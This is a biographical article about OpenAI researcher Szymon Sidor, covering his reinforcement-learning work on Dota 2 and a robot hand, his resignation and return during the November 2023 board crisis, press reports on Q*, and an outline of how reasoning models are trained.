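# Szymon Sidor at OpenAI: research, the 2023 board crisis and public statements on AGI

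## From programming camps in Poland to large-scale reinforcement learning, up to 2019

Szymon Sidor is a Polish-born computer scientist and a Technical Fellow at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. Sidor has worked there since the company's early years, mostly alongside Jakub Pachocki, a former schoolmate who is now OpenAI's chief scientist. Their joint work includes a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, as well as the language model GPT-4 and the reasoning models that OpenAI began to release in 2024. Sidor has rarely talked about this history in public. Sidor also resigned and came back when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive for a few days in November 2023. Over the same years, Sidor went from doubting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, to taking it seriously.

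### School, MIT and the move to OpenAI

Sidor and Pachocki met as teenagers on Poland's Baltic coast. In *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Before AGI*, Pachocki said that a computer science teacher had drawn both of them to their high school. The published transcript garbles the name of the teacher, Ryszard Szubartowski, and places the school in Gdańsk, though it was more probably the Third High School in nearby Gdynia. Sidor thought they first saw each other at one of the camps where talented Polish pupils study advanced computer science. Pachocki estimated that these camps took up about two months of every year. In *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (2025), an episode of OpenAI's podcast, Sidor said that they were "more like colleagues" at school and became friends after they had left.

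Sidor went on to Cambridge and then to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to pursue a doctorate in robotics, but found the field disappointing and thought of dropping out. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, held Sidor's attention, at first only as the engineering problem of spreading one network's training over many machines. Sidor then rebuilt a published game-playing program, the deep Q-network, and was surprised that it worked at all. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, convinced Sidor to work in the field. DeepMind was Sidor's first choice of employer, but its interviewers asked about machine learning theory, which Sidor knew nothing about, and turned Sidor down. OpenAI appealed to Sidor because it was well funded and respected Polish programmers were going there.

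The best evidence for when Sidor joined OpenAI is a staff notice, *Team update*, which lists Sidor and Pachocki among the people who had arrived since the previous notice. The company then had 45 people. The notice is undated, but its contents point to January 2017, and the previous one seems to be *Team update August*, from 2016. That would put Sidor's start in the second half of 2016 or the first weeks of 2017. According to the notice, Sidor had already worked on file-processing infrastructure at Dropbox, question answering at the start-up MetaMind and reinforcement learning at another start-up, Vicarious, and had earned a master's degree from MIT. For the degree, Sidor had tried to use reinforcement learning for multi-step reasoning about natural language, a problem Sidor and Pachocki returned to years later with far larger machines.

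Sidor has said that Pachocki walks around the office thinking about how to study a problem, while he himself wants to jump in and collect data. He called this only a first approximation, since Pachocki is also a good engineer. In the same *Before AGI* interview, Pachocki said that the hard part of a problem is often believing that it has a solution, and that he got that belief from Sidor's optimism.

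### Learning from reward, and the bugs that hide in it

In reinforcement learning (RL) a program learns by acting. At each step the program, known as the agent, receives a description of the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks: for any state, the policy gives each possible action a probability. Nobody shows the agent the right move. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

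R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The closer it is to 1, the further ahead the agent has reason to plan.

The scheme is general enough to cover almost any task, but it is hard to code correctly. In May 2017 OpenAI began to publish a collection of carefully tested RL programs called OpenAI Baselines. *OpenAI Baselines* (Dhariwal, Hesse and colleagues, 2017) lists ten authors, including Sidor. The first release was the deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the return that would follow each possible action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. In the accompanying post, *OpenAI Baselines: DQN*, OpenAI (2017) described how the agent had played badly on Seaquest, an Atari game set under water. The programmers had converted the screens of Atari games to grey to save computation. When they looked at the converted images, they found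 that the fish had disappeared because the conversion gave green the wrong weight. The error had not crashed the program, so the agent had kept training on images without fish.

A second example from the post is a sentence in DeepMind's original paper that recommends clipping the error term to between −1 and 1. The correct reading is to clip the slope of the quantity that training minimizes, so that large errors still push the network in the right direction, but with a force that stops growing. Clipping the quantity itself seems the more natural reading, but it makes the quantity flat wherever the error is large, so the network receives no correction when its estimate is furthest off. An agent with this mistake still learns, but less well. OpenAI looked through ten popular reimplementations of RL algorithms and found subtle bugs in six.

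In 2025, Sidor recalled writing a first post for OpenAI's website about bugs of this sort, including one in colour processing, a description that closely matches this post. In Y Combinator's 2017 podcast *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, Sidor listed the skills the work needed and put writing bug-free code near the top, because many bugs only make training slightly worse and it can take a day to get the number that reveals them. The team found them mainly by rereading the code, and sometimes gave up good modular structure to have fewer lines in which to make mistakes.

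Some of Sidor's other work in 2017 was on alternatives to standard RL. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, written with Tim Salimans and others, tried random changes to a network's parameters on many machines at once and moved the parameters towards the changes that scored best. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, written with Matthias Plappert and others, got agents to try new things by adding randomness to their parameters instead of to each action. Sidor also published a study of self-play with Pachocki and three other colleagues, in which simulated bodies learned physical skills by competing with one another.

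### Dota 2 and the plan to find the breaking point

Many researchers at OpenAI were then inventing new RL algorithms. Sidor complained to Y Combinator that people kept adding features to their models while doing very little to understand "the existing methods and their limits". He and Pachocki instead planned to take a known algorithm, give it more and more computing power, and learn from how it failed. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later described this as scaling up RL "to see where it broke". They tested the approach on the game Dota 2, which OpenAI had picked largely because it was popular, ran on Linux and let programs connect to it.

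In Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling one character, or hero, compete to destroy a building in the other team's base. Sidor had to play for about 500 hours to follow the game. The OpenAI team began with a reduced version, one hero against one. The engineer Rafał Józefowicz spent some three months writing a bot by hand, with rules for every situation. When Sidor came back from a holiday, Pachocki had an RL bot, a week or two old, that was already beating the handwritten one.

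In August 2017 the team took this bot to The International, the game's world championship, to play professionals in private. It lost a game to a player known as Pajkatt, who bought an item early that no opponent had bought early in training. The team addressed this by including that early purchase in some practice games. They had no time to restart training, so several of them stayed up all night to modify a network partway through its training. Sidor spent six hours on index arithmetic, while two colleagues reviewed every change together because nobody trusted one tired person to do it. Later that week the bot went undefeated against SumaiL, one of the best players in the world. At a party after the event, ordinary players on about fifty computers found many ways to beat it.

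*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains why the full game is much harder. The paper's system, OpenAI Five, made around 20,000 decisions in a match of about 45 minutes, while a chess game usually takes 80 moves and a Go game 150. Each team sees only the part of the map near its own units and has to guess the rest. At every decision, the system took in some 16,000 numbers and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, compared with about 35 legal moves in chess.

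OpenAI Five consisted of five copies of one neural network, one copy for each hero, with about 159 million parameters and a memory of what had happened so far in the match. It started from random parameters and learned only by self-play, without human games to imitate. Rapid, OpenAI's in-house system for running RL across many machines, kept the following loop going for months:

1. Rollout machines, which are ordinary processors, ran many copies of the game at about half speed. In 80 per cent of the games the newest network played itself. In the others it played older versions, so that it did not settle into a strategy that worked only against its current self.
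2. A separate pool of graphics processors (GPUs) received each hero's observations, ran them through the network and sent back actions.
3. After every 256 decisions, about 34 seconds of play, the rollout machines passed their records to a third group, the optimizer GPUs. Each of these worked out from a random sample how the parameters ought to change, and the system averaged the answers. At the peak there were 1,536 optimizers, and one update drew on 2,949,120 moments of play.
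4. After 32 updates the optimizers published a new version of the network, and the GPUs that chose the actions switched to it.

The rule for the updates was proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that OpenAI had published in 2017. For each recorded action the system estimates an advantage A, which is how much better things went than they would have gone on average from the same state. Let ρ be the probability of that action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO adjusts the network to maximize the average of

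min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A )

where ε is usually about 0.2. If an action turned out well, the total rises as the action becomes likelier, but only until its probability has grown by a fifth; beyond that there is nothing to gain. For an action that turned out badly, the gain stops once the probability has fallen by a fifth. The policy thus moves in small steps and does not lurch after a few lucky games.

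Winning alone gives little feedback on 20,000 decisions, so the reward also included measures that human players track, such as kills and gold, minus what the enemy team earned. During training, OpenAI also raised γ, the discount factor that sets how much future rewards count. This lengthened the half-life of a future reward from 46 seconds to five minutes, according to *OpenAI Five* (OpenAI, 2018), a progress report that Sidor co-wrote. The longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second.

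Much of the difficulty was in sending data between machines. Early on, the rollout machines waited for a whole match to finish before sending anything, and by then the data was several hours old and thousands of updates out of date. Training on it was often useless or harmful. Berner and colleagues later found that a lag of only eight versions, a few minutes in a run of many months, slowed learning badly, and that using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. As with the missing fish, neither fault stops the training.

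OpenAI trained OpenAI Five in a single run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. The game's publisher kept changing the rules, and the team kept adding to what the network could observe and do, so they enlarged and rewired the network more than twenty times without losing its skill. They called this surgery, a tidier form of what they had done overnight in 2017. By the deciding match, the run had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, roughly 7 × 10²² operations. That figure covers only the optimizers, which made up about 30 per cent of the cost. The system had lost to professionals at The International in August 2018. OpenAI attributed the later victories mainly to eight times more training compute, and said the system had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years in total.

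On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, becoming the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esports game. For four days that month anyone could play against it, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. Excluding 3,140 wins in games that the human side abandoned, it won 4,075 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99 per cent.

OpenAI Five played a restricted version of the game. It could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes that players normally choose from. The team had removed items that let one player control several units, and handwritten rules determined what the heroes bought. The system also received the full state of the game at once as data, whereas a person has to look around the screen and click.

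These limits narrow the claim that OpenAI had beaten humans at Dota 2, but they matter less for what Sidor and Pachocki had set out to learn. They had expected to hit a barrier and have to rethink their approach. "It just kind of worked," Pachocki said in *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor*, and they spent two years scaling up in search of the barrier. An existing kind of algorithm proved able to plan over such long stretches, though most researchers, including OpenAI's own, had believed a new kind would be needed. The algorithm was simple, but the system around it took much more work. By Sidor's account, the one-against-one bot took perhaps a few person-weeks of machine-learning science, and nearly everything else was engineering. The bot also benefited from a hand-built reward. When the team rewarded it only for winning or losing, it learned about ten times more slowly and ended up weaker.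 Adding machines brought less than proportional gains, and in early training a batch of data eight times as large made learning only about two and a half times as fast. Berner and colleagues extended the result only to two-sided contests that a computer can simulate many times in parallel.

The OpenAI Five paper credits only Pachocki and Sidor with setting the research direction throughout the project, "including developing the first version of Rapid". It also lists Sidor among the people who built the one-against-one system and OpenAI Five, but not among those who wrote the paper. There is no record of how Pachocki and Sidor divided the direction and the code between them. The Org's *Szymon Sidor*, an online staff profile without stated sources, gives "Rapid Lead" as one of Sidor's former titles at OpenAI, which would fit the credit for Rapid.

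### The same system and a robot hand

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, used Rapid outside games to teach a robot hand to turn a block in its palm. They ran OpenAI Five's version of PPO without modification. The hand had five fingers and 24 joints. It had to turn the block to match a target orientation, then the next target, and so on until it dropped the block. The reward at each step was the decrease in the angle between the block's orientation and the target, plus 5 for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block.

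RL needs millions of attempts, which would wear out any physical hand, so all the training took place in simulation, at about two simulated years per hour. But no simulator models friction, tendons or the give of a fingertip exactly, and a policy can come to depend on the errors. The team therefore trained the policy in many slightly different simulations. At the start of each attempt, the program drew new values for the masses (from half to one and a half times the measured ones), friction, gravity and much else. It also added noise to the sensors, delays to the motors and small random shoves to the block. A policy that copes with all these variations has a fair chance of coping with the real hand. The network's memory helped it adapt. After five seconds of handling, the researchers could tell from its internal state, in 80 per cent of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than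 average.

They then counted successful rotations in a row on the real hand, with ten trials for each condition and a ceiling of 50.

| Condition | Median | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Block, tracked by markers | 13 | 1 and 50 |
| Same, with one wrist joint locked | 28.5 | 9 and 50 |
| Block, located by cameras | 11.5 | 1 and 46 |
| Eight-sided prism | 5 | 1 and 27 |
| Block, policy without memory | 3.5 | 0 and 15 |
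| Block, no randomization in training | 0 | 0 and 6 |

The median for the block in simulation was 50, so a wide gap remained, and ten trials ranging from 1 to 50 give only a rough measure. Even so, the last row leaves little doubt that without randomization, a policy that did well in the simulator could do almost nothing with a real block. With randomization, reaching the same level of skill took about 100 years of simulated practice instead of three, or 50 hours of training instead of an hour and a half. Rapid made that much training practical.

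The experiment became a standard reference. *Isaac Gym* (2021) reproduced the task in a GPU-based simulator, and *DexMani* (2026) still randomizes its simulations when training robot hands to rotate objects.

Sidor's contribution to the robot hand is much less clear than his contribution to Dota 2. The paper lists sixteen authors alphabetically, without describing their individual contributions. Sidor and Pachocki are both listed, but neither is credited on the 2019 sequel, in which OpenAI's robotics team taught the hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Their absence would make sense if they had worked on the training system rather than the robotics, but no colleague has said so in print.

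## Resignation and return in the board crisis of November 2023

By the autumn of 2023, Sidor had been at OpenAI for about seven years, and Pachocki had become its director of research. ChatGPT, then a year old, had made the company famous, and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in it. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit in 2015 and later created a business that could take investors, because it needed more money than donors would give. The nonprofit still controlled that business, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft, the other investors or the staff. Their duty was to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

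The board had six members, so any four made a majority. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy expert from Georgetown University.

### The resignations of 17 November

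On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. The board announced that it had lost confidence in his leadership. The directors also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company and report to the new chief executive, as Giles reported in *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* (2023). A few hours later Brockman wrote on X, "based on today's news, I quit". He testified in 2026 in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company and Altman. Brockman said he had learned of both decisions in an eight-minute call and that nobody had told him why he was losing his seat.

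Pachocki, Sidor and Aleksander Madry resigned the same night. Madry, a professor at MIT, had joined OpenAI in May 2023 and led a team that assessed the dangers of AI. The Information, a technology news site, broke the story, citing several unnamed people who said the three had told associates they were resigning. Saturday's reports added no new sources. *Three high-level OpenAI researchers have quit* (2023) was a short summary of The Information's article. Polskie Radio's *Key Polish AI researchers leave OpenAI amidst leadership shake-up* (2023) relied on a Polish agency's report, which was itself based on The Information's, and wrongly described Brockman as a dismissed chief executive. On Monday, Brockman became the first person directly involved to name the three publicly as leaving with him. The Information also called Sidor "a seven-year researcher", which fits a start in the second half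 of 2016 better than one in early 2017.

Sidor is not known to have made any public statement during the crisis, including about why he resigned. Madry, who now hosts the *Before AGI* podcast, asked his guests where they had been and how they had felt near the end of the episode *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor*. Their answers are in the last ten minutes of the recording, but the free transcript stops well before then.

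It is a fairly safe inference that Sidor left in support of Altman and Brockman. Sidor resigned within hours of Brockman, a colleague from the Dota 2 project, was then listed among the leaders of Brockman and Altman's next venture, and came back when they did. But the timing does not show whether the motive was loyalty to Altman, loyalty to Pachocki, anger at how the board had acted, or a guess that the company was about to fall apart anyway.

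That night, The Information interpreted the departures as a sign of "immense disappointment" among some employees and of old divisions at OpenAI over safety practices. The disappointment is clear, but the safety explanation is harder to reconcile with who left. Madry, one of the three people who resigned over Altman's dismissal, led the team that studied AI risks. If the board had acted for the sake of safety, he is among the last people one would expect to leave in protest.

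### Phoenix and the Microsoft offer

On Saturday morning, the group met at Altman's house and began designing a replacement for OpenAI. Brockman said in a podcast interview, Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, that it was a backup company called "Phoenix". He said at the trial that several people had quit alongside him and started planning the new company together. Sidor was presumably among them, since he had resigned the night before and was on Brockman's list two days later. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called to ask whether something terrible had happened. Brockman told him that nothing had, and after that a start-up inside Microsoft became a second option.

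Meanwhile investors and many employees were pressing the board to take Altman back. On Sunday the board refused and replaced its interim chief executive, chief technology officer Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

Brockman's reply on X, dated 20 November, is the clearest record of Sidor's part in the crisis. He wrote, "We are going to build something new & it will be incredible," and listed five accounts under "Initial leadership (more soon)": @merettm (Pachocki), @sidorszymon (Sidor), @aleks_madry (Madry), @sama (Altman) and @gdb (Brockman). Marketing Mind, an Indian trade site, reproduced the post in full. Axios' *Microsoft hires Sam Altman and Greg Brockman* (2023) identified Pachocki, Sidor and Madry from the post and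 reported that all three had resigned the previous Friday.

Brockman's post counted Sidor among the founders of the next venture but does not show that he had taken a job at Microsoft, though APH Networks' *Microsoft hires ex-OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman to lead new AI group* reported that he had. There was hardly time for contracts. Altman afterwards thanked Microsoft's leaders for being ready to take everyone in "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal", so for Altman, at least, the new unit was a fallback in case he could not get OpenAI back.

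### The staff letter and the return

On the same Monday, OpenAI's employees wrote to the board asking the directors to resign. They threatened to leave if Altman did not come back, and noted that Microsoft had offered them all jobs. *He's Back* (Newman, 2023) reports that more than 700 people, nearly the whole staff, made the threat. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, announced on X that he regretted it and also signed the letter, which Brockman described as the turning point.

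The chief executive of Salesforce also invited OpenAI's researchers to send their CVs directly to him. Fortune (2023) concluded that OpenAI could not withstand such an exodus and that this ended the revolt against Altman. Some of the signatories may have been less eager to leave than they sounded. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who keeps a bibliography on Altman, lists an article by Hays and others from that December with the headline "OpenAI Employees Really, Really Did Not Want to Go Work for Microsoft". The signatories also had money at stake. Another entry in the bibliography, from the first days of the crisis, concerns a planned share sale, at a valuation of $86 billion, that Altman's dismissal had put in jeopardy.

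Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep a seat. 404 Media noted in *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'* that almost all the people who had dismissed Altman were gone. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats. OpenAI formally reinstated Altman on Wednesday 29 November, Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*.

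OpenAI published Altman's message to the staff that day, together with one from Taylor. Both thanked the employees, and Altman wrote a separate paragraph about the three researchers, saying "Jakub, Szymon, and Aleksander are exceptional talents and I'm so happy they have rejoined". Sidor was therefore back by 29 November, though the message doesn't give the day he returned. Altman also wrote that OpenAI had not lost "a single employee", which was true by then only because Sidor and the others had reversed their resignations.

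### The board's reasons

The old board had said very little about why it acted, and even Toner later gave few details. In a December interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, summarised by Fortune (2023), Toner said the directors had wanted to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission. She said the trouble had been a lack of trust and had nothing to do with AI safety. She declined to describe the incident that led to the dismissal, but said a lawyer for OpenAI had tried to pressure her into reversing the decision after the staff threatened to leave.

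She was more direct in May 2024, when, in her first long interview on the subject, she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Hetzner, 2024). She said that Altman could explain away any single case, but that after years of such cases all four directors had concluded they could not believe what he told them. A board cannot supervise a chief executive if it has to doubt everything he or she tells it.

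In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors at their request. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it, perhaps all, came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo in a self-deleting form because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions "disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. The directors' case against Altman was much fuller than the public or the staff could have known in 2023, but it was partly second-hand. Sutskever admitted that he had believed what Murati told him about other executives without checking it with them, and said he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters in such cases. He thought the board had rushed because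 it was inexperienced.

The new board also commissioned an inquiry from the law firm WilmerHale, which Taylor and Summers chose in December 2023. OpenAI announced the outcome on 8 March 2024. The lawyers found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman, not from worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. They also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to their concerns. Altman then rejoined the board. An obvious weakness of the review is that the two directors who oversaw it owed their seats to the agreement that had brought Altman back. OpenAI also published only a summary.

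Still, the two sides nearly agree on the cause of the dismissal. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from 2026, Brockman blamed "interpersonal tensions" that the company had failed to deal with in time, and saw no direct link to the success of ChatGPT. Toner, WilmerHale and Brockman had very different interests in the matter, yet none of them described it as a dispute about technology or safety. The reported letter to the board about a research project called Q* is therefore unlikely to have been the cause. The two sides disagree about whether Altman's conduct was bad enough to justify dismissal. Musk's trial did not decide that question. Witnesses repeatedly discussed whether Altman and Musk could be trusted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, but the claims before the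 court were about OpenAI's turn towards profit. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed those claims after an advisory jury sided with Altman.

### A rescue, or a board without power

Many of OpenAI's employees saw the episode as a rescue. Four board members had removed the head of a successful company on a Friday afternoon and would not say what he had done. They had not prepared the staff, the investors or even the board's own chair. Nobody at OpenAI could judge whether the decision served the mission, and it was threatening to destroy the organisation meant to carry that mission out. On this view, the employees used the only means they had, and it worked. Altman wrote afterwards that OpenAI had not lost a customer. The WilmerHale findings on procedure and Sutskever's remark about haste also support this view.

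An unexplained decision may still be sound. The staff had not heard the board's reasons or read Sutskever's memo when they threatened to leave, so they could not know that the reasons were bad. They also had a financial interest in the outcome, because a share sale was pending.

Critics of the outcome conclude instead that a board in OpenAI's position can dismiss a chief executive only if the staff accept it. OpenAI had given its board power over the chief executive so that it could stop the company when its commercial interests and its mission conflicted. The board used that power once and had to give way within five days, although no court overruled it and nobody found a flaw in its authority. The directors controlled a legal entity, but OpenAI's value lay in the knowledge of several hundred people who could all go to work for Microsoft, which had the computers and the money to employ them.

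Sutskever recalled in his deposition that, during the crisis, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered, in effect, that it would be consistent. Logically, she had a point, since a nonprofit with a duty to humanity might in some circumstances have to let its own company fail. Sutskever agreed that this could be true in extreme cases, but said that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. The employees had even less reason to accept the argument, because nobody had told them what danger could justify losing the company.

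The structural lesson is probably mostly right, but one case cannot fully establish it. The board acted very clumsily, and a board that had laid out its evidence on the first day might have kept enough of the staff to hold its ground. The directors also came away with something, since Altman stayed off the board until March 2024, D'Angelo remained on it, and there was an outside review. One can believe both that the staff were right to resist this decision and that their success left future boards weaker.

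Sidor's own opinion of the crisis is hard to find. In the *Before AGI* interview, Sidor said that OpenAI's mission statement was not among the reasons for joining. Pachocki discussed governance in the same interview, with future systems in mind. He said that an automated system that can develop new technologies, and that a small number of people can operate, has "very profound consequences for governance" and for the balance of power. The outcome of the board crisis depended on OpenAI's need for its researchers. A company that had automated their work would be much less vulnerable to a letter like the one of 20 November.

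### What three resignations could do

Pachocki, Sidor and Madry resigned on Friday night, when leaving was still risky because Microsoft had not yet offered jobs to OpenAI's staff and there was no letter signed by hundreds of colleagues. The employees who signed Monday's letter threatened to leave only if the board refused their demands, and they had jobs waiting at Microsoft if it did. The three resignations made that threat easier to believe. They also showed the directors, on the first evening, that the damage would reach the research staff as well as Altman's friends in management.

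Pachocki and Sidor also mattered to the backup plan. Altman and Brockman could raise money for a new company or negotiate with Microsoft, but they also needed people who knew how to train the largest models. Pachocki ran OpenAI's research, and he and Sidor had led the main training run for GPT-4, the company's best model at the time. Altman later wrote in a tribute that "OpenAI would not be OpenAI without" the two of them. He had good reason to praise people who had resigned over his dismissal, so this is weak evidence of what the board thought in November 2023. The tribute's list of their work is better evidence that a rival company employing both would have been a serious competitor.

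Three resignations alone could not have forced the board to reinstate Altman, because a company of that size can lose three senior researchers and carry on. On Sunday, two days after they had left, the directors were still refusing to bring him back and had just appointed Shear. They relented only after Microsoft's offer, Sutskever's change of mind and the letter from nearly the whole staff, all of which came within about a day of one another. Sidor's resignation probably helped start the staff protest, but if it had stopped at three people, Altman would most likely have gone to Microsoft, and Sidor with him.

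## From GPT-4 to Q* and o1: the work on reasoning models

### GPT-4 and a shortcut in the data

After Dota 2, Sidor and Pachocki moved to language models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, got most of its knowledge in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Altman wrote in his tribute to the two that they had led GPT-4's pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report lists Pachocki as overall lead of pretraining and lead for optimization, and Sidor as vice lead for optimization. "Led" therefore fits Pachocki better than Sidor, who was second in one of several teams. But optimization, the procedure that turns a model's prediction errors into changes to its parameters, is central to pretraining. OpenAI kept the details of GPT-4's size and training secret, so it is hard to tell from his title what Sidor did.

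*Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* includes a story about the pair's work on pretraining, though the story doesn't name GPT-4. The transcript attributes it to Pachocki, but its speaker labels are not always reliable. When the two began to look at pretraining, they found that the batches of text were not independent samples. Because terabytes of text are awkward to handle, engineers had taken a shortcut and processed the data in small, separate chunks.

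Training relies on each batch being a fair sample of the whole collection, because the correction computed from the batch stands in for the correction that all the text would give. Suppose half of a collection is recipes, half is court rulings, and each update to the model uses a batch of 100 passages. If the program draws each passage independently, a batch holds about 50 recipes, typically give or take 5. If it instead loads the text in chunks of ten neighbouring passages, all of the same kind, a batch is only ten independent draws. The number of recipes then typically varies by about 16, so some updates pull the model towards cookery and others towards law. In general, chunks of m similar passages make this variation √m times as large.

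The fix took a few days to design and a few more to program, and brought modest gains. As with the bugs in OpenAI Baselines, the model had kept learning despite the fault. Sidor's own favourite collaboration with Pachocki was a similar investigation. Neural networks sometimes "spike randomly" during training, and the two once decided to find out why by inspecting, in the transcript's words, "every single individual math model". Sidor probably said "matmul", programmers' shorthand for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a network's computation.

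### What the press reported about Q*

OpenAI's work on reasoning models first became public through leaks. On 22 November 2023, just after OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, The Information reported a breakthrough that would let the company "develop far more powerful artificial intelligence models", as quoted in Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project*. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI's reported 'superintelligence' breakthrough is so big it nearly destroyed the company*, the advance involved training on cleaner, computer-generated data. The Information credited the breakthrough to Sutskever and named Pachocki and Sidor as the researchers who had used his work to build Q\* (pronounced "Q-Star"), a model that could solve mathematical problems it had not seen before. Palazzolo's follow-up in The Information, *Why OpenAI’s Breakthrough Isn’t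 a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI*, credited the model to "senior OpenAI researchers".

Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) named neither Sidor nor Pachocki. One of its sources said that Q*, given vast computing resources, could solve certain math problems at a grade-school level, and that this had made researchers very optimistic. Arithmetic was still difficult for models at the time. In *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead*, Sidor recalled that about two years earlier a model would fail to multiply two four-digit numbers. Reuters also described an "AI scientist" team, formed from the Code Gen and Math Gen groups, that was trying to improve the reasoning of existing models.

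Reuters also cited two unnamed people who said that several researchers had written to the board before Altman's dismissal to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The sources described the letter as one item in a longer list of the board's grievances. Reuters had not seen the letter, got no reply from its reported writers, and could not verify what Q* could do. It first reported that Murati had told employees the letter precipitated the board's actions, but later changed the story to say only that an internal message had acknowledged Q* and a letter. OpenAI disputed the later version too, saying in a statement carried by SiliconANGLE (2023) that Murati had told staff what the media reports were about without commenting on their accuracy.

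Alex Heath of The Verge had a source who denied that any such letter had reached the directors and said that research progress played no part in the dismissal. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* pointed out that Heath had one anonymous source, while Reuters had two. Both accounts could be partly true if researchers wrote a letter that never reached the directors. The existence of Q* is better supported than that of the letter, since two newsrooms reported on the project and its mathematics. The day before his dismissal, Altman had said that he had recently been present for a major advance, the fourth in OpenAI's history, but he did not say what it was. When an interviewer later raised the subject, he declined to comment on "any specific thing or project", according to BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q\* AI Breakthrough?*.

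OpenAI had not explained the name Q*, so people without inside knowledge guessed at what it was. In reinforcement learning, Q usually stands for the return expected from an action, as in "deep Q-network", and an asterisk marks the best achievable value. Understanding AI guessed that Q* combined a language model, and perhaps reinforcement learning, with the kind of search AlphaGo used, in which the program explores a tree of possible moves. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought it was an attempt at planning.

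The guess about RL proved more accurate than the one about search. Understanding AI noted that a model could abandon a bad line of reasoning simply by writing more text, but said this would not scale and that the model needed something like a backspace key. But OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, learned to go back and correct itself within one long text. Sequoia Capital described this ability as emergent in its introduction to an interview with o1's researchers.

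### How a reasoning model learns

A language model does better at multi-step problems if it writes the steps down. Its training text contains "5 + 6 = 11" thousands of times, but probably never

((5 + 6 − 3 − 3 − 1) / 2 + 3 + 7) / 3 + 4 = 8

which is the calculation behind a puzzle about apples in the Understanding AI article. A chain of thought breaks this into sums the model knows, and the text it has already written serves as scratch paper.

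In earlier published work, OpenAI had tried to choose the best of many such chains. In 2021 its researchers had a model write 100 solutions to a school problem and used a second model, a verifier, to pick one. Two small models used this way roughly matched a single model 30 times as large. By May 2023 OpenAI was training verifiers to judge every step, which worked better, but people had to mark 800,000 steps.

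RL can do without that marking if a program can check the final answer. OpenAI has not published the exact algorithm behind o1, but in outline a common version works like this:

1. The pretrained model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a programming task with tests.
2. It writes several attempts, each with a chain of thought and an answer. The attempts differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
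3. A program compares each answer with the right one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. It ignores the steps.
4. The system subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
5. An update makes every word in the attempts with a positive advantage a little more likely, and every word in the others a little less. Then the loop starts again with new problems.

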